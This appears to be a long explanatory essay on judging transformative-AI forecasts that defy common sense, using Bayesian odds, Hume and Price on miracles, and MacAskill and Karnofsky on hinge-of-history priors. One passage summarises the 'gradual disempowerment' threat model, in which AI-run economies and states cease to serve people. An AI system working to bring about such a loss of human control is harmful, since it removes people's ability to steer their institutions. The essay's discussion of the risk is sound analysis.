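# How to judge forecasts of transformative AI that defy common sense

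## What makes a forecast of transformative AI seem too wild to believe?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to bring a qualitatively different future, for example by automating the work that advances science and technology. Holden Karnofsky uses the term this way in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose staff had written several long reports on when such AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a member of that staff, used a narrower definition, under which AI is transformative if it makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year. Karnofsky's definition also covers forecasts that do not mention growth.

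Many people reject these forecasts without disputing any step of the argument. They do so because the conclusion clashes with their common-sense expectation, usually unstated, that the coming decades will bring change of about the same pace and kind as the recent past. It is hard to tell whether that reaction is sound without knowing exactly what a given forecast claims.

### Three forecasts

The first example is the replacement of the best human AI researchers. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of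 these forecasters, had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps four fifths of the speed-up.

A stranger forecast is that AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, doubling every two or three years. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021) asked whether such a change is possible in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. At the faster pace, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which lasted from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. Davidson's proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods fed more people,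 who came up with more ideas, so growth sped up. This loop ended around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier. AI that could do research as well as people would restart it, because its ideas would pay for more and better AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

Davidson gave explosive growth at least a 10% chance of happening by 2100. He based this on a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time and a more than one-in-three chance that it then leads to explosive growth. He also gave at least a 25% chance to a slowdown in which the economy doubles only about every fifty years. A reader who finds explosive growth unlikely may therefore agree with him.

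The strangest prospect is a civilisation that humans no longer run. Karnofsky thought that transformative AI, if it came, had at least an even chance of soon leading to a world in which humans are "no longer the main force in world events". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a sudden takeover or a plot among machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because neither could function without people. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and people spend their wages on what they want. If machines do the work more cheaply, that money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this "might sound implausible".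 They respond to the objection that people would notice and stop it by arguing that the firms that gain from replacing people would also use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion.

AI researchers treat an existential catastrophe from AI as possible. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given far higher numbers. Among people who came to the Harvard event described in the paper, the median answer beforehand was around 50%. They had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap, but a forecast that seems wild to one group can still be an ordinary opinion in another.

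### What common sense expects instead

People seldom put the common-sense expectation into numbers, but *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did so by surveying economists, AI specialists, members of the public and forecasters with strong track records. In every group the median respondent expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections. The economists expected this even though they gave a 61% chance that by 2030 AI would at least be able to do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced human five days. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks, and even then they forecast growth of only about 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study lists reasons for expecting modest growth, including that electrification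 and computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants take years to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a theory behind this expectation. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) classes AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. Asked what the world would look like in 2027, they replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They argue that benefits and harms come when people use a technology, and that use has to wait for products, habits, organisations and laws. This argument has little to do with limits on what AI can do, so on this view neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their position.

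### Where the forecasts part from common sense

A forecast of transformative AI can defy common sense because it predicts very fast or very large changes, gives our own time a special place in history, or relies on an unfamiliar mechanism.

The forecast about AI researchers seems wild mostly because of its speed. Someone can accept that machines will do AI research one day and still doubt that it will happen by 2027. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, makes the same distinction about several beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: that AI will soon improve itself, surpass the most capable humans and transform the world. He observes that each belief combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go, and a sceptic may accept only the view about direction.

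A forecast can also seem wild because of the size of the change it predicts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, which would be a very large claim even over a century.

People are also suspicious of anyone who claims that the present generation will decide the course of history, since most centuries cannot be the most important one. Karnofsky says this thought is close to what made him hesitate most in the past. Part of his answer is that every view of humanity's long-run future turns out to be wild. The suspicion is not specific to AI and would apply equally to someone who made the same claim about nuclear war or world government.

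A forecast is also hard to believe when its mechanism is unfamiliar, because people have nothing to picture. In his "most important century" series, Karnofsky describes "digital people", conscious people made of software who could be copied, reset or run at different speeds, and he admits that his thesis has a "wacky, sci-fi feel". The speed of gradual disempowerment is hardly an obstacle to belief. The idea that institutions serve us because they need our labour is harder to accept, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has ever seen institutions without that need.

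It helps to keep these apart because different evidence bears on each. A measurement of how fast an AI company's research is moving is evidence about speed, but it is almost no evidence about whether an economy can grow by 30% a year. The experts studied by Karger and colleagues disagreed mostly about size. Their forecasts for the long-run economy differed mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different beliefs about the pace of AI progress.

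### The comparison behind "too wild"

Karnofsky, who had the "too wild" reaction himself at first, argues that when people call a claim too wild but can't fault it, there is usually a simple and relevant way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely, whatever the arguments for it. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, a listener can doubt her without finding a flaw in the business plan, because very few startups end up like Google, even among those whose founders were sure they would. Similarly, a prediction that college will be obsolete in ten years seems unlikely because college has been far from obsolete for hundreds of years.

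The diagnosis is useful because it turns a feeling into a comparison that we can question. We can ask what sets this startup apart from the others, or why this decade should differ from all the decades in which college stayed important. Karnofsky finds several such comparisons behind the reaction to transformative AI: the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, enthusiasts have promised too much of AI before, and most people who think their cause is of global importance have to be wrong. He allows that some people's disbelief may rest on none of these and may not break down into more basic reasons.

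He also distrusts comparisons as broad as the one about important causes. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and a habit of thought that would reliably convince them that they don't seems dangerous to him. This is only half convincing, because a rule that misleads only the few who live in exceptional times may have an excellent record. But the rule goes wrong when it leaves no room for evidence that one's own case is the exception.

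### Prior, evidence, posterior

Bayesian reasoning, the method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, gives these comparisons an exact form. The *reference class* is the set of past cases to which a new case is compared. It suggests a *prior*, the probability one gives the claim before counting the evidence in question. The *Bayes factor* measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The prior and the evidence together give the *posterior*, the probability one should give the claim afterwards.

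Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 startups in every 10,000 become giants, so the prior for any one of them is 0.1%. A founder who claims that her startup will become a giant shows that its sales have tripled three years running. If 80% of future giants and 8% of other startups can show this, the Bayes factor is 80 divided by 8, or 10. Of the 10,000 startups, 8 future giants and about 800 others have such growth, so her startup's chance of becoming a giant is 8 in roughly 808, or about 1%. Her evidence is good, since it makes her claim about ten times as probable, but the claim is still very likely false.

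The listener might object that her startup should not be compared with all startups, since demanding investors have already picked it, and 1 in 100 of the companies they pick becomes a giant. If her sales record is just as telling within that group, the same calculation gives 80 giants and about 790 other companies with such a record, so her chance of building a giant is 9%. Her sales are the same, but changing the reference class moved the answer about as much as the evidence did, which is why disputes over wild claims are so often about what to compare them with.

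### What a feeling of absurdity is worth

Most people skip such calculations and doubt claims that feel absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, calls this the absurdity heuristic. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an account in which a claim seems absurd when it breaks a surface regularity, such as that things fall down or that medicine cures people. The heuristic usually works because exceptions to such regularities are rare.

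Yudkowsky names three circumstances in which the sense that a claim is absurd misleads. People may know an underlying law that should override what surface appearances suggest, as when a calculation of buoyancy shows that a helium balloon will rise. They may have abstract evidence, such as statistics, that the feeling of absurdity wrongly outweighs. Or the surface pattern they rely on may not last for the whole period of the forecast, which he thinks is the normal case over fifty years. In 1913, people accusing Lee de Forest of fraud cited as proof his "absurd" statements that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky still thinks some things can be ruled out, since as far as he knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy.

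He concludes that over the last few centuries people who cried "absurd" predicted worse than people who said "I don't know". That is probably too strong, because absurd ideas that came true are easy to list, while nobody keeps a list of the ones that came to nothing. The comparison also depends on how small a probability "absurd" stands for. Suppose one of ten absurd-sounding forecasts comes true. Someone who gave each forecast 1% assigned about nine times as much probability to that result as someone who gave each even odds. If the sceptic had said one in ten thousand instead, the person with even odds would have won by a factor of nearly ten. Someone who said 10% would have beaten them all. Heeding the feeling that a forecast is absurd therefore does less harm than turning that feeling into a tiny probability.

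The feeling that a forecast is absurd is often just a quick, intuitive judgment based on a reference class, so it can also be counted twice. Someone who has already set a low prior because the world rarely changes fast should not lower it again because fast change feels absurd.

Alexander argues that nobody can entirely avoid relying on the sense that a claim is absurd. His example is Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. One could calculate that it would cost ten times its budget, but the calculation assumes that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everybody else, and that assumption ultimately rests on the alternative seeming absurd. Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, offers only partial remedies. One is to keep a record of one's predictions. If the things a person gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that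 person dismisses claims too early. Another is to ask why a claim came up at all. A project on which a government stakes $500 billion needs more scrutiny than a number drawn from a hat, and anyone who calls the project absurd should offer some explanation of why the government would waste the money. Alexander grants that explaining a belief by its holder's motives is a poor way to argue.

### Two opposite mistakes

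One way to misjudge a strange forecast is to reject a true claim because it is odd. A person who hears of evolution, knows that monkeys do not turn into humans and thinks no further has done this. The opposite mistake is to accept a false claim because its argument has no visible flaw. When Alexander was young a friend recommended him a book full of studies that seemed to prove extrasensory perception, and the rebuttals he could find were mostly jeers. A reader who could not fault the studies, and who met only jeers on the other side, might easily have ended up a believer. Caution against either mistake makes the other likelier, so a general resolve to be more open-minded, or more hard-headed, does not help much. A careful judge asks instead, of the particular forecast:

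1. How strong would the evidence have to be to make so extraordinary a claim credible?
2. How low should its starting probability be, and which reference class sets it?
3. Which well-supported beliefs would have to go if the forecast were true?
4. Does the ordinary alternative hold together once somebody spells it out?
5. How far into the future can a trend carry the conclusion?
6. How much weight does the evidence deserve when it is itself unusual?
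7. What is the right response to an argument that one cannot fault and still does not believe?
8. How have ordinary and surprising forecasts of AI turned out so far?

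## How strong must the evidence for an extraordinary claim be?

The usual answer is that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made this slogan famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979), in a discussion of claims such as levitation and alien visitors. The philosopher David Thorstad has since used it against the hypothesis that AI will rapidly improve itself until it far surpasses us. But Sagan never defined "extraordinary", as Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, so nobody can use the slogan to work out how much evidence is enough.

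Deming traces the idea behind the slogan to eighteenth-century disputes about miracles. Participants in those disputes found a much more exact rule, which applies equally well to forecasts.

### Hume's test

The philosopher David Hume asks, in the chapter "Of Miracles" of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), when we should believe a witness who reports a miracle, which he defines as a violation of a law of nature. We believe in such laws because we have never experienced an exception, but witnesses quite often lie or make mistakes. If a man says he saw a dead person come back to life, Hume therefore asks whether it would be stranger for this to have happened or for the man to be lying or mistaken. He will "always reject the greater miracle", so he believes the man only if a false report would be even more miraculous than a resurrection.

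Hume then argues that no report of a miracle has ever met this standard, because none had enough witnesses whose good sense, learning and honesty were beyond doubt. He imagines that Queen Elizabeth's doctors, court and parliament declare that she died, lay buried for a month and then returned to rule for three more years. He would be surprised that so many people said so, but he would sooner believe in a vast fraud than in her return from the dead.

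The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later wrote that the more extraordinary an event is, the more it needs strong proofs, which is nearly Sagan's slogan. By then Richard Price had found a serious problem with Hume's test.

### Price's newspaper

Price was a minister, a pioneer of insurance mathematics and a friend of Thomas Bayes, after whom Bayesian reasoning is named. Price published Bayes's essay in 1763, after Bayes had died. *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) finds that Price wrote roughly half of it and that he wanted to refute Hume on miracles. In 1767 he attacked Hume openly, in an essay reprinted in John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000).

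Price objected that people rightly believe improbable things on ordinary testimony all the time. When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with 50,000 tickets, it reports an event that had a probability of 1 in 50,000 before the draw. Newspapers make mistakes far more often than that, so by Hume's test a mistake seems to be the smaller miracle, and we should reject the report. We would have to reject it whatever number the newspaper printed, which is absurd.

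He also imagined a newspaper that is right only two times in three. It prints nine reports of uncommon events, such as a death by lightning, a birth of triplets or a person reaching the age of a hundred. Each event is rarer than a mistake in the newspaper. A reader who rejects all nine reports for that reason treats the newspaper as if it were never right, although it is right six times in nine.

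Price concluded from such cases that improbability does not in itself weaken testimony. In his view, if an honest witness is right nine times in ten, we should give whatever the witness reports a probability of nine in ten, however unlikely it was beforehand. Hume wrote to Price that this way of putting the matter was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". The reasoning is sound for lotteries, but Price also applied it to miracles, where it can fail badly.

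### How much is enough

The easiest way to see this is to write Bayes' theorem in terms of odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999, and a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The theorem then becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. To make it 90% likely, the evidence must raise its odds from 1:999 to 9:1, which requires a Bayes factor of 9 × 999 = 8,991, or about 9,000. The founder whose sales had tripled three years running had evidence with a factor of 10, about 900 times too weak. Making the claim 50% likely would take a factor of 999. A claim that starts at 10% needs a factor of only 81 to reach 90%, so two people who disagree about the prior will also reasonably disagree about how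 strong the evidence must be.

Laplace's own examples show that one ordinary witness can supply a factor as large as 9,000. In each of them, the event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the witness gives a true report nine times in ten.

| What the witness reports | Probability of this report if it is true | Probability of this report if it is false | Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
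| Number 79 came out of an urn holding 1,000 numbers | 90% | about 0.01% | 8,991 | 90% |
| The same, but the witness gains if people believe that it was 79 | 90% | about 1.1% | 81 | 7.5% |
| A white ball came out of an urn holding 999 black balls and one white | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.9% |

The witness who has nothing to gain is wrong one time in ten, but he could give any of 999 wrong numbers, so he says "79" by mistake only about once in 10,000 draws. If he has money on 79, he will tend to name it when he lies. Laplace supposes that he does so in one lie out of nine, and this alone reduces the probability that he is telling the truth from 90% to 7.5%. In the example with the balls, a witness who is wrong about a black ball can only call it white. All his errors about black balls therefore produce the same startling report, which is almost certainly false.

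This explains why we can trust Price's newspaper. Suppose it is right two times in three, and its mistakes are equally likely to be any of the other 49,999 numbers. Its report then has a Bayes factor of about 100,000, which is just enough to raise the probability that the reported number is correct from 1 in 50,000 to two in three.

A report of a miracle may be much more like the white ball. People who invent or imagine wonders tend to choose the same few, such as healings and returns from the dead, so false reports of a resurrection are far more common than false reports of one particular lottery number. Price partly recognised this. He remarked that we readily believe that ticket 1,500 came first in a lottery but hesitate over ticket 1, although the two are equally improbable, because somebody might make up a story about ticket 1. A report's credibility therefore depends on how likely people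 would be to tell that particular story if it were false.

Evidence for a claim about AI is stronger when we would be less likely to see it if the claim were false. A company that is looking for investors has a reason to predict that AI will transform the world whether or not it will, so the prediction alone is weak evidence. A correct forecast of an exact figure a year ahead is stronger evidence, because there were so many ways for it to be wrong.

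### What Hume got wrong, and what he got right

Earman is much harsher on Hume than Price was. He first objects to Hume's view that uniform experience is a "proof" that leaves no room for doubt. If that means an exception to a law of nature has a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero. Physicists have never seen a proton decay, yet they spend money on looking for it, which would be senseless if the uniform record had ruled it out. Hume himself discusses an Indian prince who had never encountered frost and refused to believe in it. Hume says the prince reasoned correctly and needed very strong testimony to change his mind, but no testimony could have been strong enough if uniform experience gives certainty.

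Earman also criticizes Hume's test when it allows for small probabilities instead of zero. He takes it to mean that testimony makes a miracle credible only if the miracle is more likely than not given the testimony, which is true but obvious. Hume adds that even when the testimony outweighs the evidence against the miracle, we must subtract the force of that opposing evidence. Earman replies that this counts the miracle's improbability twice. Someone who lowers an already low prior because a forecast feels absurd makes the same mistake.

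Hume's defenders answer that he claimed less than this. Parsons, in *Hume on Miracles*, points out that Hume was attacking miracles that people cite to establish a religion, and that he allowed that testimony might be enough to establish other breaks in the usual course of nature. Hume's example is eight days of darkness over the whole earth. If writers in every language recorded it and travellers found the same tradition everywhere, he thought philosophers should accept it as certain. In 1768 he also softened his claim that testimony for a miracle could never amount even to a probability, saying only that it never had.

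Hume would more readily believe reports of worldwide darkness than of a resurrection, but George Campbell, another of his early critics, said he could not conceive of a greater miracle than the darkness. Hume's best answer is that people in every age have been taken in by religious wonders, whereas it is hard to see how writers in every country would come to invent the same eight days of darkness. This is a good argument about the probability of a false report. Even the "truism" is useful to readers who are impressed by a witness's honesty and forget to ask how often honest people report wonders that did not happen.

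Price also argued that Hume underestimated the combined evidence of several independent witnesses, and *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) treats this as his basic argument. The witnesses' Bayes factors multiply, so if each is only twice as likely to report an event when it has happened as when it hasn't, twenty of them together supply a factor of about a million. Earman shows that they need not be reliable in the ordinary sense. Each could report the event 45% of the time when it hasn't happened, as long as he reports it 90% of the time when it has.

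Yet Earman says that he would not believe in alien abductions even if hundreds of millions of people claimed to have experienced one. Many of them have seen the same television programmes, so their stories are not independent, and he suspects something like the collective hysteria of a faith-healing meeting. He would find a piece of a flying saucer more convincing. In practice his position is close to Hume's, but his disbelief depends on claims about the witnesses that someone could investigate and might find to be false.

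### Strong evidence can be dull

Evidence for an astonishing claim need not be astonishing itself, though the slogan may suggest otherwise. Mark Xu gives an example in *Strong Evidence Is Common*. Perhaps one person in a million, at most, has his name. Yet if he tells a stranger his name, the stranger would probably bet at 20 to 1 that it is on his driving licence. His statement, which took three seconds, therefore supplied a Bayes factor of 20 million. As with the lottery report, the evidence is strong because, of the many people who give false names, almost none would give that one.

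The strength of evidence depends on the claim it is supposed to support. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a partly joking reply, describes somebody who says "no" when asked if he is evil. Evil people would say "no" too, so his answer hardly changes the odds that he is evil. But it is fairly good evidence that he speaks English.

Deming understands the slogan differently. He takes from Hume the idea that a claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict it, and that extraordinary evidence means even more observations in its favour. On this view, if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one sightings of floating lead to convince us.

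This cannot be right as an account of evidence, because some observations are much stronger evidence than others. Campbell imagined living near a ferry that had crossed the river and returned safely a thousand times. One day a stranger tells him seriously that he has just watched it sink. A sensible person would think the stranger is probably right, even though his is one report against a couple of thousand safe crossings. Ferries sometimes sink, and a stranger is very unlikely to invent such a thing.

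Deming is more convincing about which claims should count as extraordinary. He complains that people use the slogan to put down ideas just because they are new. His example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid set off a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago. Critics called it extraordinary, although its supporters could point to iridium and glass spherules in the sediment. He argues that observations count against a claim only if they are about the same thing as the claim. Millions of observations of falling stones were not evidence against the aeroplane, because stones have no wings or engines.

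A believer in explosive growth could borrow this argument. The long record of growth at a few per cent a year comes from economies where people did the research, so it does not flatly contradict a forecast about economies where machines do it. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the record as a refutation, but it does not make the forecast likely. Most of the flying machines proposed before 1903 had wings too, and they did not fly. Deming is wrong to say that a single success with a new cold-fusion apparatus would leave the evidence "one-to-zero" in favour, because a faulty measurement could produce the same result, and faulty measurements are common.

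It is better to call evidence extraordinary when it would be very improbable if the claim were false and much more probable if the claim were true. Both conditions are necessary. For example, the exact order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but it is evidence of cheating only if cheating would have made that order more likely.

### The ceiling that error sets

The chance of a false report limits how much even a good source can prove. If the source would make the same report with probability *r* when the claim is false, the Bayes factor is at most 1/*r*, because the probability of the report when the claim is true is at most 1.

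Suppose, for illustration, that a team of forecasters would have a 1 in 20 chance of announcing that transformative AI is near even if it were not. Their announcement then has a Bayes factor of at most 20, which can raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 2%, or a prior of 10% to about 69%. The announcement's detail and the team's confidence matter only if they make a false announcement less likely. When a company blacks out the part of a report that would let readers check a result, readers must allow for a higher chance that the company would have reported the result even if it were false. A proof that a computer has checked line by line leaves very little room for error about the theorem itself.

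Here *r* is the probability that the source makes this particular error, not the source's overall rate of error. The witness in the lottery is wrong one time in ten, but his *r* for number 79 is about 1 in 10,000.

A second source can raise a claim's probability above the ceiling, but only if it would not be wrong for the same reason as the first. Take a claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and two sources that would each support it falsely 1% of the time. Either source alone can raise it to 9% at most. If their errors are independent, the two together can multiply the odds by 10,000, which brings the claim to about 91%. But if there is a 1 in 500 chance that both relied on the same bad data, they can multiply the odds by no more than 500. The claim then cannot get above about 33%, and adding more sources that used the same data would not help. The same problem can arise when several forecasters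 change their minds at once. Lifland and colleagues all moved towards earlier dates, but largely because of METR's estimate, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if each had found a separate reason.

### When the argument may be wrong

Arguments can fail just as witnesses can, and this matters most when an argument ends in an extreme probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, take the case of a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader also has to consider that it may not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability the reader needs is

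P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 1,000, and that even if there is a flaw the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The part of the sum that comes from a flawed argument is then one in a million. This swamps the original one in a billion, and the catastrophe is about a thousand times as likely as the report's figure suggests.

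A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may lie in the theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it. It may lie in the model, as when American scientists in 1954 expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium. It may also be a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

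Ord and colleagues applied this to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, New York, below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, and even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The safety case did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but anyone alive to make that argument would have to be on a planet that had survived. Nobody noticed this until the collider had been running for five years.

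Some physicists' estimates were much more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate like that depends on the physicists' assumptions, and nobody is that sure of any set of assumptions. Even if the chance of a flaw in them were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the true figure would be at least 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

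The formula works against confident predictions in the same way. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an argument about AI is unsound, and that without the argument we would put the probability of transformative AI by some date at 10%. If the argument's conclusion is that the chance is one in a million, the formula gives about 0.5%. If its conclusion is that the chance is 99.9%, the formula gives about 95.4%. With these numbers, the answer always lies between 0.5% and 95.5%, whatever the argument's conclusion. Sceptics who think they have proved that transformative AI is practically impossible have to allow for the chance that their argument is unsound, and so do enthusiasts who think they have proved that it is practically certain.

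Some claims can still be dismissed, even though no argument is infallible. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. They also accept that some very small probabilities are trustworthy, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery. Independent arguments also reduce the risk of error. The study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave two arguments that they were safe. The first was that any black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that if they did not, and could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have consumed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Both arguments would have to fail for the study to be badly wrong.

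Doubt about an argument should therefore move the answer towards P(X|not A), which can be very small, rather than towards fifty-fifty. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A) for the collider. For a forecast of transformative AI, it is roughly the probability one would give if nobody had ever made the argument, so it depends on the prior.

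## How low should the starting probability be?

The prior for a forecast of transformative AI, which is the probability one gives it before looking at any AI systems, depends heavily on what one compares the forecast with. Someone who treats our century as one among all past and future centuries may start from odds of millions to one against, while someone who treats AI research as one ambitious research programme among many may start from a probability of about 1 in 12.

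### Few centuries can be the most important

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case for a very low starting probability in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He assessed the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, in a civilisation that will one day spread to the stars. He counts people as influential if they can do a lot of good, in expectation, by spending a given amount of money or effort directly instead of investing it for later.

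MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which you treat yourself as equally likely to be anyone in the population before you look at the evidence. A Scot's prior probability of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland, for example, is 100 in 5.4 million. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, your prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If people settle even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion may still be to come, and the probability falls to one in a million trillion.

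Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of more than 10 million. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial that barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3. He sees little reason to give informal arguments about the future much more weight than that.

When a stranger states his name, that can raise the odds that it is his name by a factor of 20 million, so a low starting probability is not enough to reject a claim. MacAskill's better point is that the claim that we live at the most important time in history is "fishy" as well as improbable, because people could easily come to believe it if it were false. Events in our own time are vivid to us, and we don't know what will happen in the distant future. People who want more action against extinction risks, as he does, also have a motive to overrate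 those risks. In the third century BC Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The conquest succeeded and shaped China for two thousand years, but few people today would call it the most important moment in history.

### Why an early century is not a typical one

Karnofsky puts the argument in terms of centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the same number lie ahead, a given century has a prior probability of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that probability drops below 1 in 10 million.

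He replies that if we have billions of years ahead of us, we are among the very earliest people, which makes it much more plausible that our time is unusually important. Early generations can affect all later ones, while nobody can affect the past. A small civilisation on one planet can also die out in a way that one spread over many stars cannot.

Suppose there will be 10 million centuries in all and ours is among the first 50,000. If the most important century is equally likely to fall anywhere, ours has a 1 in 10 million chance of being it. But if there is an even chance that it falls among the first 50,000, each of those has on average a 1 in 100,000 chance, a hundred times higher. This second figure would be the same if civilisation lasted a thousand times longer, so the long future that made MacAskill's prior so small no longer affects the result.

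Karnofsky then asks when people might launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Humans went from the first civilisations to computers and space probes in only about 100 centuries, so he thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance of a launch within the next 100 centuries. That averages about 1 in 1,000 per century.

MacAskill's own concessions also lead to a probability of about 1 in 1,000. He thinks the best argument that our time is special is its rapid economic growth, which cannot last for another 10,000 years. He says that someone who gives even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Dividing that 10% evenly among 100 centuries gives each one a 1 in 1,000 chance. But he doesn't think this argument favours our century over the others in the next few millennia.

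Karnofsky claims a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another. Starting from 1 in 1,000, he needs a Bayes factor of 999 × 15/85, or about 180, to reach 15%, and 999 × 30/70, or about 430, to reach 30%. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a factor of six to eight, would be enough. If he had stayed at 1 in 100,000, he would have needed a factor between 18,000 and 43,000.

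Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a prior that already favours early people. MacAskill would rather count our earliness as evidence. He objects that Ord's prior makes the answer depend heavily on the choice of reference class, and that Ord treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful". Earliness leads to the same posterior whether we count it in the prior or as evidence, as long as we count it only once, so the substantive disagreement is about how much more likely early people are to be influential.

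Another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen (2022), objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill made a vast future part of the claim, when many people who think our time is decisive think so because humanity may not survive it. When the number of people still to come is uncertain, one should calculate the prior for each possible number and then average the results. Calculating a single prior from the average number of people gives a very different answer. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, this possibility alone gives a prior of 10% × 1 million / 7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000, that we are among the million most influential people. That is more than ten trillion times the prior of one in a million trillion that MacAskill gets for a galactic future.

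Mogensen also sees a tension between MacAskill's low prior and his other main argument, that later people will be more influential than we are because influence has kept growing with knowledge. That argument implies that we are more influential than everyone before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so under the self-sampling assumption the prior for being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. If a little knowledge of history is enough to overcome that prior, such low priors are easier to overcome than they seem.

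### A decisive century and transformative AI are different claims

One objection to the whole comparison with other centuries is that transformative AI could arrive this century without making it the most important one. Suppose AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and ten more changes of that size follow in later centuries. The forecast of transformative AI would then be right even though ours probably wouldn't be the most important century. The two claims differ even more under MacAskill's definition of influence, because a century could bring enormous change that nobody alive at the time knew how to steer.

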